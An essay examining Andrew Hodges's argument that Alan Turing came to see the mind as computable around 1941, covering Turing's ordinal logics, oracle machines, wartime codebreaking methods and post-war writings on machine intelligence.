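# Andrew Hodges on how Turing came to see the mind as computable

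## What did Turing say about intuition in 1938?

Andrew Hodges, a mathematician at Wadham College, Oxford, wrote *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), a biography of the British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing (1912–1954). In *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose* (2000), he argues that Turing's view of the mind changed during the Second World War. He says that Turing was open in 1938 to the idea that mathematical intuition goes beyond anything a machine can do, but decided in about 1941 that machine-like processes account for everything the brain does. The evidence for the earlier attitude comes mostly from Turing's difficult doctoral thesis, which he wrote at Princeton in 1938 and published in 1939.

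### Machines and unprovable truths

Two years earlier, Turing had defined what it means to follow a method. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a finite table of rules and an unlimited paper tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time, and the rules determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square along, and which of its finitely many states it enters next. Turing based the design on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Something is computable if some Turing machine can work it out, and uncomputable otherwise. The digits of π are computable because one finite table can generate as many of them as anyone wants.

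Some definite questions have uncomputable answers. Hodges's *Alan Turing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Turing's proof that no machine can always determine whether a given machine will go on printing digits for ever. The proof is what logicians call a diagonal argument. Suppose some machine could always determine this. Then one could build a new machine that goes through the never-ending printers in order and prints a digit different from the first digit of the first, then a digit different from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new machine also prints for ever, so it has a place in the list, say the hundredth. Its hundredth digit would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible, so the machine we supposed cannot exist.

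Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931 on formal systems, in which fixed axioms and rules of inference settle what counts as a proof. Welch sets out Gödel's two theorems in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*. If a consistent system has an effectively listed set of axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is some statement it can neither prove nor refute. It also cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. Someone who accepts the system as sound will also accept that it never contradicts itself, and so will take that sentence to be true. A statement that is unprovable in the system but can apparently be seen to be true from outside it is called a Gödel sentence.

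### The ordinal logics

If one can see that a Gödel sentence is true, why not add it to the axioms? Turing did this over and over. The purpose, as Turing put it in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, was "to avoid as far as possible the effects of" Gödel's theorem. A simplified version of the series runs like this:

- L0 is ordinary arithmetic.
- L1 is L0 with the extra axiom "L0 is consistent".
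- L2 is L1 with the extra axiom "L1 is consistent", and so on through every finite stage.
- Lω has all the axioms of L0, L1, L2 and the rest.
- Lω+1 is Lω with the extra axiom "Lω is consistent".

L1 proves something that L0 cannot, but Gödel's theorem applies to L1 too, and to every later system. Pooling all the finite stages gives no escape, because Lω is one more formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. The symbol ω stands for the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals number the places in a queue that can carry on after infinitely many places, and an ordinal logic is Turing's scheme for attaching a formal system to each such place. (Turing's main example started from a version of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* and added rather more at each step: for every statement F, the axiom "if the previous system proves F, then F". Put a plain falsehood in place of F and the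 axiom amounts to consistency.)

The series eventually proves every true statement of one important kind. These statements say that every number has some property P, where anyone can check mechanically whether a particular number has P. Fermat's last theorem, unproved in 1938, has this form. Turing showed that if such a statement is true, then some system at level ω+1 proves it. He commented that his own theorem "as usual is of no value". *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) remarks that the result can at first seem to mean that one could come to know any truth of this kind simply by iterating consistency statements.

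The sentence "Lω is consistent" must specify the axioms of Lω. There are infinitely many of them, so the sentence needs a recipe for generating the stages one after another. The system therefore depends on the recipe, which serves as a name for the ordinal, and one ordinal has many names. Turing called these names ordinal formulae, and his proof uses the freedom to choose a peculiar one.

To prove that every number has P, we build the recipe by testing the numbers in order. As long as each number passes, the recipe's next entry is an ordinary name for a finite stage. If a number fails, the entry at that point is a rogue expression, which Turing constructed to be its own successor. The recipe therefore names ω if every number has P, and no ordinal otherwise. The system attached to the rogue entry comes one step after itself, so its axioms include the statement that it is consistent, and by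 Gödel's second theorem any such system is inconsistent. The starting system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if some number lacks P, the system built on this recipe is inconsistent. One stage further up, an axiom states that the system built on this recipe is consistent. Together, these imply that every number has P.

The derivation can be carried out whether or not the statement is true. But if the recipe does not name an ordinal, as Welch points out, the system is inconsistent and proves anything. So nobody should trust the proof before knowing that the recipe names an ordinal. The recipe does so only if every number has P, which is the conclusion the proof was meant to establish.

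Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, describe a simpler construction with the same effect, by the logician Georg Kreisel, which they call a "rather cheap trick". It puts the whole numbers in their usual order unless some number lacks P, in which case all the numbers after the first such number go in reverse. An order represents an ordinal only if every descending sequence in it comes to an end. If every number has P, the order is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which represents an ordinal. If 50 is the first number without P, then 51, 52, 53 and so on form a descending sequence that never ends, so the order represents no ordinal.

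Turing proved that no general mechanical test can screen out bad names, meaning formulae that don't name ordinals. If there were such a test, one could use it to list all the ordinal formulae, then construct from the list a formula for the ordinal obtained by laying all the listed ordinals end to end. That ordinal would be bigger than any on the list, so the list would have left its formula out. Welch adds that deciding whether something names an ordinal is generally harder than answering the original arithmetical question, and that Turing's method therefore yields no new arithmetical knowledge.

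Turing had hoped the scheme would also grade theorems by depth, with deeper theorems needing larger ordinals. That makes sense only if different names for the same ordinal yield the same theorems, and he proved that, with almost any reasonable notation, this requirement is incompatible with completeness. He also expected his main ordinal logic to prove every truth in a wider class, the "number-theoretic" theorems described below, but he could not prove it, and the logician Solomon Feferman later refuted the conjecture. In 1962 Feferman showed that iterating a stronger principle does prove every truth of arithmetic, though according to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), the proof again relies on non-standard definitions of the axioms.

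Turing wrote that Gödel's theorem shows no satisfying system for proving number-theoretic theorems can be wholly mechanical. A complete ordinal logic would confine the non-mechanical steps to verifying that particular formulae are ordinal formulae, meaning that they name ordinals. The rest would be routine manipulation of symbols. A mathematician who used to need some insight into Fermat's last theorem would instead need insight into whether a formula names an ordinal. This is easy for small ordinals whose names are built up in the obvious way, but for the names that the completeness proof supplies, it is no easier than the original problem.

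### Intuition, ingenuity and patience

Turing didn't explain what he thought his technical work was for until section 11, some fifty pages in. He suggested that mathematical reasoning combines two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity helps intuition by arranging propositions, and perhaps figures or drawings, so that nobody could seriously doubt the intuitive steps still needed. In a footnote, he set aside the faculty he called most important, the one that distinguishes interesting topics from others, and treated the mathematician purely as someone who determines whether propositions are true.

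Turing's example of intuition is simply judging that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. A detailed argument leads to the same result. That argument also involves intuitive judgments, but they are less open to criticism than the first one. Intuition in this sense is ordinary and is present in small steps as well as large ones. Turing wrote that its judgments are often "but by no means invariably" correct.

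A formal logic reduces the need for intuition by fixing in advance rules of inference that are always intuitively valid. Ingenuity then has the more definite role of choosing which permitted steps lead to the desired theorem. Turing observed that before Gödel, some people thought a finite set of rules might replace every intuitive judgment in mathematics. Gödel's theorem ruled this out. Turing therefore stopped trying to economise on ingenuity and assumed an unlimited supply of it, to see how much intuition would still be needed.

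The assumption is less drastic than it seems. Beccuti (2024), in *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*, illustrates this with elementary theorems, such as that if p is smaller than q then p² is smaller than q². A formal proof is a tree, with axioms or earlier theorems at the tips and the theorem at the root. Each rule takes only finitely many premises, so a machine, or a person with plenty of time, can generate the possible trees one after another and will eventually find a proof if the system contains one. In this way, as Turing says, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Intuition can't be replaced in a comparable way, because searching a system's proofs will never turn up its Gödel sentence, and no mechanical procedure recognises all the ordinal formulae.

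Since some intuition had to stay, Turing considered what a logic that allows for it should do. It should show clearly which steps are intuitive and which are purely formal, and it should put as little strain on the intuition as possible. Above all, it must lead to correct results whenever the intuitive steps are correct. He rejected his own main example by this last standard, because nobody knew whether all the number-theoretic theorems of its starting system were true. He thought more highly of a system by his supervisor, Alonzo Church.

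### The oracle

The oracle, the paper's most famous idea, has a much smaller part in it. In section 4 Turing supposed that one could somehow get the answer to any number-theoretic problem by consulting "a kind of oracle as it were". He declined to say more about its nature, except "that it cannot be a machine".

In the technical sense used here, a "number-theoretic" theorem is a statement that some primitive recursive function (a kind of mechanically calculable function) takes the value zero for infinitely many numbers. Equivalently, it is a statement that for every number x there is a number y standing in some checkable relation to it. Welch's example is the twin primes conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Turing showed that every such theorem is equivalent to the statement that a certain machine prints digits for ever. For twin primes, the machine could search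 through the numbers and print a 0 whenever it finds a pair. It would print for ever if and only if the conjecture is true.

So the oracle answers the question that Turing had proved uncomputable in 1936. Hodges, in his 2000 talk, describes it more loosely as answering the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine ever stops. The halting problem is easier, because if a machine is going to stop, running it for long enough will show that it does. No run of any length can show that a machine will print for ever, and in general none can show that it won't, because a machine that has printed nothing for a million steps may print again. An oracle for halting could determine whether a machine will print at least one more digit after a given point, but the machine prints for ever only if the answer is yes at every point.

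Turing then described o-machines. These follow a table of rules like any Turing machine, except that in one special state the next move depends on the oracle's answer about a formula written on the tape. (Hodges and the philosopher Jack Copeland later disagreed about whether an o-machine counts as a machine.) Turing introduced them only to give an example of a problem that is not number-theoretic, and he found one in the question of which o-machines print for ever. The diagonal argument carries over directly. If an o-machine could answer that question for all o-machines, one could use it to build another that prints for ever but differs from every o-machine that does so, including itself, which is a contradiction. An oracle that settles every number-theoretic question about ordinary machines therefore still does not settle which o-machines print for ever.

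*Truth and Turing* notes that the discussion of the oracle takes up about a page and a half. Turing returned to the idea only once, to remark that an oracle for recognising ordinal formulae would run into the same argument. He never connected the oracle with intuition. Max Newman, whose Cambridge lectures had introduced Turing to logic, made that connection in 1955, when he likened the oracle to a mathematician "having an idea". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rightly treats the comparison with caution. The oracle gives an immediate answer to whether any given machine will print for ever, which no human being can do.

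Turing's theorems all concern what machines and formal systems cannot do. He assumed that people sometimes see the truth of statements that a given system cannot prove, but he did not argue that anyone can recognise every ordinal formula, which a person would have to do to outdo every machine at the task. After giving the example of the primes, he said he would not try to explain the idea of intuition any more explicitly. Hodges observes that the word "brain" does not occur in the paper, and in *Turing* (2002), an encyclopedia entry, he adds that Turing did not ask how intuition is physically embodied. Turing may have thought that the brain does something uncomputable when a mathematician sees that a Gödel sentence is true, or he may have had no opinion; he did not explain in the paper how a brain comes to have intuitions.

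## What change does Hodges describe, and why does he date it to about 1941?

In his 1983 biography of Turing, Hodges dated the change to 1936, when Turing finished the paper that introduced Turing machines. Since 1997 he has dated it to about 1941, when Turing was leading the work on German naval messages at Bletchley Park, the headquarters of Britain's wartime codebreakers. Hodges has also revised his description of the change, from mainly a shift in Turing's interests to mainly a shift in what Turing believed about the mind.

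### From 1936 to 1941

The young Turing had wondered whether the unpredictability of atoms explains free will, and the main result of his 1936 paper concerned what machines cannot do. After the war, he wrote mostly about how much they can do. Hodges said in his 2000 talk that he had needed to choose a date for this change, and the 1936 paper seemed a natural choice because it also described a universal machine. This is a single Turing machine that can read any other Turing machine's table of rules and do whatever that machine would have done. In *Update to Alan Turing*, his online notes to the biography, Hodges recalls that he had described this discovery there as "almost equally miraculous" to a machine that could solve every mathematical problem, which Turing had just proved impossible. Turing's hobbies also fit the early date. From 1937 he built electrical machinery himself, including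 a device made of relays (electrically operated switches) that multiplied binary numbers for a cipher system.

Turing's doctoral thesis is a problem for the view that he turned to what machines can do in 1936, because two years later he was studying what they can't do. Feferman, among others, regarded the thesis as a diversion from Turing's main work. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges instead treats it as the natural next step after Turing's analysis of the mind following a rule, because it considers the mind when it isn't following one.

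Hodges came to this reading through the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who had supervised his research at Oxford. Penrose argues that people can see the truth of Gödel sentences, that no machine could do the same, and that something uncomputable must therefore happen physically in the brain. Hodges says that Penrose's books stimulated the "new view" of Turing's development in his short book *Turing: A Natural Philosopher* (1997). He seems to have reached this view by asking a new question about material he already had. His 1983 biography had described the wartime conversations about chess that are now an important part of his case.

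In 2000 Hodges still had no doubt that Turing's emphasis and excitement had shifted, but he now thought the shift was less sudden and came later. He has not rewritten the biography to match. In a preface written some forty years after the biography first appeared, he says that the ideas in the 1997 book still need to go into "a consistent reassessment".

Hodges's revised thesis is that Turing was open in 1938 to the idea of uncomputable intuition, made up his mind in about 1941, and by 1945 firmly believed that computable operations were enough to account for the mind. Someone could accept the claim about 1945 but think that Turing had believed the same thing since 1936, or that he made up his mind in 1944.

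Hodges also describes Turing's starting point much more boldly in some works than in others. In his 2002 encyclopedia entry, he says only that Turing was not yet "committed to the computability of all mental acts". Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, says that Turing "apparently left open the possibility" of an uncomputable power of intuition. Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing*, says that the 1938 analysis implied uncomputable mental steps. Hodges (2003), in *The Military Use of Alan Turing*, says that Turing had "apparently accepted the standpoint of Gödel", who believed that the mind outdoes every machine.

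In 1941 Turing either reversed his opinion, if he had accepted Gödel's standpoint, or formed one for the first time, if he had merely been uncommitted. Hodges allows for both in the 2003 article, where he calls the event "a change of mind, or at least a definite clarification of mind". He is more modest still in the 2008 article, where he offers "a subtle adjustment" to the usual story that Turing spent the years after 1936 putting his theory into practice. Hodges considers that story basically correct.

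### Was Turing's mind open in 1938?

Some of Hodges's evidence is direct, consisting of Turing's own words on the question. Some is circumstantial, and we have to infer from known facts what Turing believed. The rest is conjecture about what may have influenced him.

The earliest item is an essay headed "Nature of Spirit", which Turing wrote in about April 1932, when he was 19. He was staying with the family of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died two years earlier. The Old Shirburnian Society's *Alan Turing and the ‘Nature of Spirit’* contains the full text. Turing wrote that scientists used to think complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would let them predict its whole future, including human actions. He argued that nobody can know the exact state of atoms and electrons, because our instruments are themselves made of atoms and electrons. He thought this left room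 for a will that can "determine the action of the atoms", probably in a small portion of the brain, while the rest of the body amplifies the effect. Other atoms, in his view, seem to move by pure chance because they have no such amplifier. Turing also thought that when a body dies, its spirit sooner or later finds a new one.

This is direct evidence of what Turing thought in 1932, when, as Cooper (2012) notes in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, he did not yet see the mind as mechanical. It is much weaker evidence of what he thought in 1938, because he wrote the essay before he had defined computability, and his subject was the will, not mathematical insight. Unpredictable is also not the same as uncomputable in any useful sense. Nobody can predict a run of coin tosses, but tossing coins won't tell you which Turing machines print for ever. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done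 after 1954?*, comments that "presumably he changed his mind" about a will that moves atoms, because the post-war work tends so strongly to do without such concepts. That seems right, but Turing could have done so as easily in 1935 as in 1941.

In his 1936 paper, Turing justified his machines partly by comparing their finitely many states to the "states of mind" of a person doing a calculation. Hodges argues that Turing considered only the states of a mind following a definite method, and never mentioned imagination or initiative, so the comparison should not be read as an early statement that the whole mind is a machine. The text supports Hodges, and is direct evidence that Turing had not yet claimed in print that all thinking is computable. But Turing may have believed it and had no reason to mention it in a paper about calculation.

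In 1939, Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge classes on the philosophy of mathematics. According to Hodges, nothing Turing said there reflected his later philosophy of mind either. This would be stronger evidence if the two had discussed the mind, but the Stanford entry notes that there is no record that they ever did.

Max Newman, who was much closer to Turing, compared the oracle to a mathematician "having an idea". Hodges gives this comparison weight because Newman collaborated with Turing in this period and "must reflect the tenor of Turing's discussions". Still, Newman published the remark in 1955, the year after Turing died, and he was making a comparison, not reporting something Turing had told him. Hodges thinks the comparison was "perhaps going too far", given the oracle's superhuman power.

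The comparison also has the opposite problem, because machines with an oracle have limits too. If intuition can always see one more truth beyond a given system, it can outdo the oracle as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges suggests that Newman's remark fits better with another oracle, mentioned later in Turing's thesis, that recognises ordinal formulae. Recognising them is at least the job Turing assigned to intuition. Newman's testimony is circumstantial evidence that people around Turing connected the uncomputable with human insight, but we cannot tell from it whether Turing thought that brains do uncomputable things.

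The best evidence that Turing had an open mind is still his thesis, where he wrote with no sign of doubt about unprovable formulae "seen intuitively to be correct". But Hodges admits in the 2000 talk that "we have no idea" what Turing would have said the brain was doing when someone saw this. The evidence therefore supports saying that Turing "left open the possibility" much better than saying that he "accepted the standpoint of Gödel".

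### Codebreaking without guesswork

Hodges mainly attributes Turing's view that the brain does nothing uncomputable to his success at codebreaking. The German Enigma machine enciphered messages by passing each letter through a set of rotors and a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs. To read the messages, the codebreakers had to find out how the Germans had set the machine. In late 1939 Turing and another Cambridge mathematician, Gordon Welchman, designed a machine called the Bombe to do most of the search for these settings.

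The Bombe needed a "crib", which *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes as an accurate guess at about 20 letters of the original message. For each position of the rotors, the machine tested suppositions about the plugboard, for instance that A was swapped with K. Given the crib, one supposition implied others, and a wrong one usually led to a contradiction, such as A being swapped with both K and T. If every supposition failed, the machine moved to the next rotor position. The codebreakers had to examine only the few positions it had not ruled out. In a 2016 lecture at the University of Oxford, Hodges compared this to solving tens of thousands of sudoku puzzles at great speed. He also stressed that the Bombe was not a computer, because it could carry out only one algorithm. The first Bombe was working by March 1940.

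Turing's statistical methods came closer to replacing judgment. A codebreaker with a hunch about how two messages are related could go by how promising it looks, or she could ask how much likelier each clue would be if the hunch were right than if it were wrong. A clue that is twice as likely if the hunch is right doubles the odds in its favour. Ten independent clues of that strength multiply the odds by 1,024, so a hunch that started at a thousand to one against ends up at about evens. Clues that count against the hunch lower the odds in the same way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so each clue gets a score and someone only has to add up the scores.

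Turing called the total the weight of evidence. His colleagues used it in Banburismus, a procedure done by hand that helped them narrow down the settings of the naval Enigma. In *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, Sale quotes a wartime colleague who credited Turing with most of the theoretical work in the naval section and singled out the scoring technique. Hodges thinks mechanising judgment in this way was "perhaps a key step" in persuading Turing that human intelligence could be mechanised without limit.

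In the second part of his 2000 talk, Hodges says he thinks Turing concluded that the brain could be a machine so complicated that it seems not to follow rules at all. In 1936 Turing had analysed people who follow explicit rules, but a process can be computable even if nobody is aware of the rule behind it. A codebreaker's hunch may feel nothing like arithmetic and yet come from something like adding up scores in her brain. A machine that modifies its own rules can also behave in ways its designer did not foresee. Nobody would then need anything uncomputable to explain why thinking doesn't feel mechanical.

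Turing invented these methods and they worked very well, but Hodges is inferring that they changed Turing's view of the mind, and he signals this by writing "I believe". The methods also still needed people to guess the crib. A more serious difficulty is that estimating the odds on a rotor setting is very different from seeing that a Gödel sentence is true. Someone could be impressed that the first could be mechanised and still think the second could not. Perhaps Turing came to see mathematical insight, too, as consisting of judgments that are usually right and sometimes wrong. His post-war argument about mistakes fits that suggestion, but no wartime document shows him making the connection.

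To convey the atmosphere, Hodges quotes a report by Jack Good and other codebreakers on Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley Park used against another German cipher. They marvelled at the "uncanny action of the typewriter" as it printed the correct scores, and recalled a novice who thought someone was playing a trick on her. But they wrote the report in 1945, about a machine from late in the war, so it can't help date the change to 1941.

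### Why 1941?

Hodges's best reason for choosing 1941 is that Turing began to talk about chess-playing machines then, after the immediate crisis over Enigma had passed. Codebreaking alone would fit almost any year of the war, since the Bombe was running in 1940 and the codebreakers went on mechanising their work until 1945. Turing discussed chess machines with colleagues, including the young statistician Jack Good. In Hodges's account, quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, the two thought of finding the best move by searching a tree of possible moves, the replies to each of them, and so on. Hodges says that Turing also began to use the word "brain" around this time, having avoided it in the thesis.

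These conversations are good evidence that Turing was interested in mechanical intelligence by about 1941, but only circumstantial evidence of what he believed about intuition. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a machine with enough time could in principle play it perfectly by working through them all. Someone who thought that mathematicians do something uncomputable could therefore still agree that a machine might play good chess. Turing also still used "intuition" for what lies outside a system of logic in a wartime letter to Newman, which Copeland discusses in *The Mathematical Objection*.

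Hodges finds two further clues in "Intelligent Machinery", a report that Turing wrote in 1948. To illustrate what people ordinarily mean by "mechanical", Turing quoted a theological book by the novelist Dorothy Sayers, which he had read at Bletchley Park in 1941, the year it came out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges says it is "likely" that Turing was already enjoying the paradox of intelligent machinery as he read it. This is conjecture, since we know only that he read the book in 1941 and quoted it in 1948.

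Turing also wrote in the report that "up to 1940" people had used only very limited machinery, and that this had encouraged them to believe machines could do only straightforward and perhaps repetitive jobs. The public knew of no great advance in machinery that year, but Hodges is confident that Turing was thinking of the Bombe, which he could not mention because it was secret. The date fits the first working Bombe very well. This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that Turing considered the Bombe a turning point in what machines could do. But he was explaining why other people underestimated machines, and he did not say that he had once underestimated them himself.

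The possible influence of brain science is the weakest part of the case. Hodges suggests in the 2008 article that Turing may have picked up current ideas about the nervous system and behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies behaviour rather than inner experience. He mentions a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as simple logical units and related their model to Turing's work on computability. Turing later referred to the paper, but it appeared two years too late to explain a decision in 1941 and could at most have strengthened a view he already held. Hodges also points out that when Turing argued in 1950 that a machine with distinct states could imitate the brain, he did not use the features of nerve cells that had inspired McCulloch and Pitts.

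Turing left almost no account of how his ideas developed, and Hodges accepts that nothing in his writings gives "a direct answer" to when Turing came to think that computable operations cover all of thought. In the 2008 article, Hodges places the change "at some point after 1938 and probably in about 1941". In the 2016 lecture, he gives no year and says only that Turing had become very keen on artificial intelligence during the war, "probably stimulated" by the success of the codebreaking.

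The signs become clearer towards the end of the war. In 1943 Turing discussed mechanising intelligence with the American mathematician Claude Shannon, and by 1944 or 1945 (Hodges gives both dates) he was telling people that he wanted to build a brain. His first known writing about intelligent machinery is in his 1946 proposal for an electronic computer, where he remarked that a machine could probably play very good chess if it were allowed to make occasional serious mistakes.

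## What do Turing's post-war writings show?

In 1946 Turing wrote a technical report for the National Physical Laboratory, which had hired him to design a computer. In this proposal he said that a machine could easily play chess, but rather badly, because chess requires intelligence and the machine had none. He then added that a machine could display intelligence, but only by risking serious mistakes. His readers must have wondered why intelligence would require that risk.

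Hodges thinks Turing was replying, without mentioning it, to the argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do what no machine can. Turing later called this the mathematical objection. If Hodges is right, Turing was already worrying in 1946 about how to reconcile the idea of intelligent machines with his doctoral thesis.

A simpler explanation is that a chess machine cannot examine every line of play, so it needs rules of thumb for choosing which moves to pursue, and these sometimes fail. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, a collection of Turing's writings with commentary, suggests that Turing probably had this kind of search in mind, since he knew its risks from the Bombe. The chess passage fits either reading, but a year later Turing explicitly connected mistakes with the theorems about what machines can't do, which makes Hodges's reading more plausible.

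### The argument from mistakes

In February 1947 Turing gave a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing. Near the end he raised the mathematical objection. For some logical systems, no machine can always tell whether a formula is provable, so a machine built for this job must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any given formula.

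A small example shows where the machine's limit comes from. Suppose a machine called Judge reads descriptions of other machines and prints "yes" if it finds that a machine will eventually give an answer, and "no" if it finds that it never will. Sometimes Judge may run for ever and print nothing. We now build a second machine, Contrary, which runs Judge on a description of Contrary and then does the opposite of what Judge predicts. (A machine can produce its own description, just as a computer program can print its own text.) There are three possibilities:

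- Judge prints "yes". Contrary then runs for ever without answering, so Judge is wrong.
- Judge prints "no". Contrary then gives an answer, so Judge is wrong.
- Judge prints nothing. Contrary waits for ever and never answers. "No" would have been correct, but Judge did not print it.

Judge therefore gives either a wrong answer about Contrary or no answer. If we somehow know that Judge never gives a wrong answer, we can work out that it will give none here, and so that Contrary will never answer. We then know an answer that Judge cannot give, which makes the mathematical objection tempting.

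Turing replied that the machine could be allowed to make mistakes. For instance, we could have Judge print "no" if it hasn't reached a verdict after a million steps. The new Judge always answers, and it is right about the original Contrary. But it will be wrong about some machines that take a very long time to answer, and about a new Contrary built to make it wrong. The theorem rules out a judge that always answers correctly, but not one that always answers and is usually right about the cases people care about.

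Human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. Turing complained that we readily overlook these blunders and give the mathematician another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He asked for "fair play", by which he meant judging both by the same standard. He also thought it unfair to compare an untaught machine with a mathematician who has had years of training. Hodges sees this plea for fair play as the origin of the imitation game, Turing's 1950 test in which a computer tries to pass for a person.

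In his 1948 report, Turing added that intelligence can even cause a mistake. As a boy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have been asked by a teacher to add up a series like 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. He saw that the terms were evenly spaced and wrote down the total, 483, at once. If the teacher had set several such sums and then one that began 23 + 34 + 45, in which the ninth term was 112 instead of 111, Gauss might have used his shortcut and got it wrong, while a duller child who added the terms one by one got it right.

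The argument from mistakes shows that Gödel's theorem leaves room for intelligent machines. The mathematical objection needs people who reliably see the truth where a machine fails, and Turing denied that people are so reliable. But the argument doesn't show that the mind is computable. A mathematician who could consult the oracle from Turing's thesis, but misread one answer in a hundred, would make mistakes. By asking each question many times, she could still settle questions that no machine can. In setting out Turing's argument, Hodges says that mathematicians can use only an algorithm, because their brains are discrete-state machines, but the argument assumes this and nothing in Gödel's theorem supports it.

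Turing had already written in 1938 that intuitive judgments are sometimes wrong, so he knew before the war that mathematicians make mistakes. He first used this point to defend machines in 1947. He may have done so because he had changed his mind about intuition, or he may have had no reason to defend intelligent machines until he was designing a computer.

### Discipline and initiative

Turing wrote the 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", after a year's leave in Cambridge. The laboratory's director dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay", and it did not appear in print until 1968. In it, Turing said that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. Discipline means following instructions, and its most extreme form is the universal machine, which carries out whatever instructions it receives. Turing defined initiative as whatever else intelligence requires,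 and admitted that this definition would have to do.

Turing suggested two ways to give a machine initiative. One was to start with an ordinary programmed computer and gradually let it make more choices. The other was to start with a machine with little organisation and train it as one trains a child. He investigated the second in some detail.

Turing's simplest untrained machines were networks of randomly connected units. Each unit has two inputs and is in state 0 or state 1. At each tick of a clock, it goes into state 0 if both its inputs were 1, and into state 1 otherwise. Turing then added a switch to every connection, which either let signals through (swapping 0 and 1) or blocked them, so that a trainer could keep the useful connections and disable the rest. He stated without proof that a large enough network with the right settings could do any required job, including that of a universal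 machine with a limited store. He thought that an infant's cortex might be an unorganised machine of this general kind.

Another of his designs learned by reward and punishment. Its table of rules had gaps. When the machine reached one, it chose what to do at random and entered the choice in the table tentatively. A "pain" signal from the teacher erased all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing worked one of these machines by hand, and suggested pencil for the tentative entries and ink for the permanent ones. After adding an external memory, he trained it into a universal machine. But he had to work out much of its internal table first, and he was disappointed that this was so unlike teaching a child.

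Turing hoped to continue his work on learning machines using electronic computers, where he could leave a machine to learn and then look in like an "inspector of schools". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses this plan. If Turing meant to run his networks as programs on an ordinary computer, he considered them computable, even though nobody would have planned their behaviour in detail.

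In Hodges's view, initiative "now played the role that 'intuition' had done in 1938". Both words refer to what the mind does when it is not following a definite method. Intuition might have been uncomputable, but Turing wanted to produce initiative from computable processes.

Hodges is clearly right that Turing thought a computer could have initiative, but it is less clear that initiative is the same thing Turing had earlier called intuition. Turing's typical example of a problem that needs initiative is to find a number with a given property. One method he suggested was to program a logical system into the computer and let it try all possible proofs until one solved the problem. In his thesis, the same search had replaced *ingenuity*, not intuition, so initiative includes much of what he had called ingenuity. The only direct answer in Turing's report to the problem of unprovable truths is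 again that intelligence doesn't require infallibility, although Copeland gives more weight to what Turing said about learning new methods.

### The brain as a finite machine

Turing made his case to a wider public in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1950. In the paper's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The paper's account of machines matters more for Hodges's purposes than the game does.

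A discrete-state machine jumps from one distinct state to another. Turing's example is a wheel with three positions that clicks round to the next one every second unless a lever holds it still. A small table shows where the wheel will go next, given its present position and that of the lever. Anyone with the table can predict what the machine will do, so a computer can imitate it, even if the machine has an enormous number of states, as long as the computer has enough storage and speed. If some discrete-state machine can do what the brain does in thinking, a suitably programmed computer can do it too.

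Turing guessed that a thousand million binary digits of storage would be enough for the imitation game. Hodges points out that this is a stronger claim than saying that thinking is computable. A Turing machine can use an unlimited amount of tape, but here Turing was saying that a fixed, finite store would be enough.

Turing thought that a discrete-state machine could imitate the brain. Hodges often says, more loosely, that Turing pictured the brain as such a machine. In the 1950 paper Turing called the nervous system "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error about the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what happens next. He argued that a computer could still imitate it, since the computer only needs to give the right sort of answer. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that uses continuous quantities and gives slightly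 inexact results. A computer could imitate its attempts at π by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 coming up 55 per cent of the time. The computer could not predict what the analyser would print on a given occasion, but an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

Hodges finds the two stages of Turing's development in the order in which the 1950 paper presents its ideas. Turing first explains computers by comparing them to a human clerk who follows a book of rules, which Hodges calls the "1936" stage. He then turns to discrete-state machines in general, which behave according to a table whether or not anyone planned it. Hodges calls this the "1941" stage, and he sees the same pattern at the end of the paper, where Turing discusses both programmed rules and a "child machine" that learns. This parallel can't help to date the second idea,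 because anyone explaining computers to philosophers in 1950 would probably have started with the clerk.

Turing's reply to another objection is better evidence for what Hodges says he believed. Some argued that humans can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. Turing agreed that no set of rules of conduct, which are rules someone can consciously follow, like "stop at a red light", could do this. But he argued that there may still be complete laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and that failing to discover them wouldn't show that they don't exist. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do with a number they had not tried. The program followed rules that an observer could not have worked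 out, which is very close to the idea that Hodges thinks Turing reached in about 1941.

Turing dealt with the mathematical objection more briefly in the paper. He repeated that people often make mistakes too, and added that someone who catches one machine in a mistake has not beaten all machines, because another machine may be cleverer.

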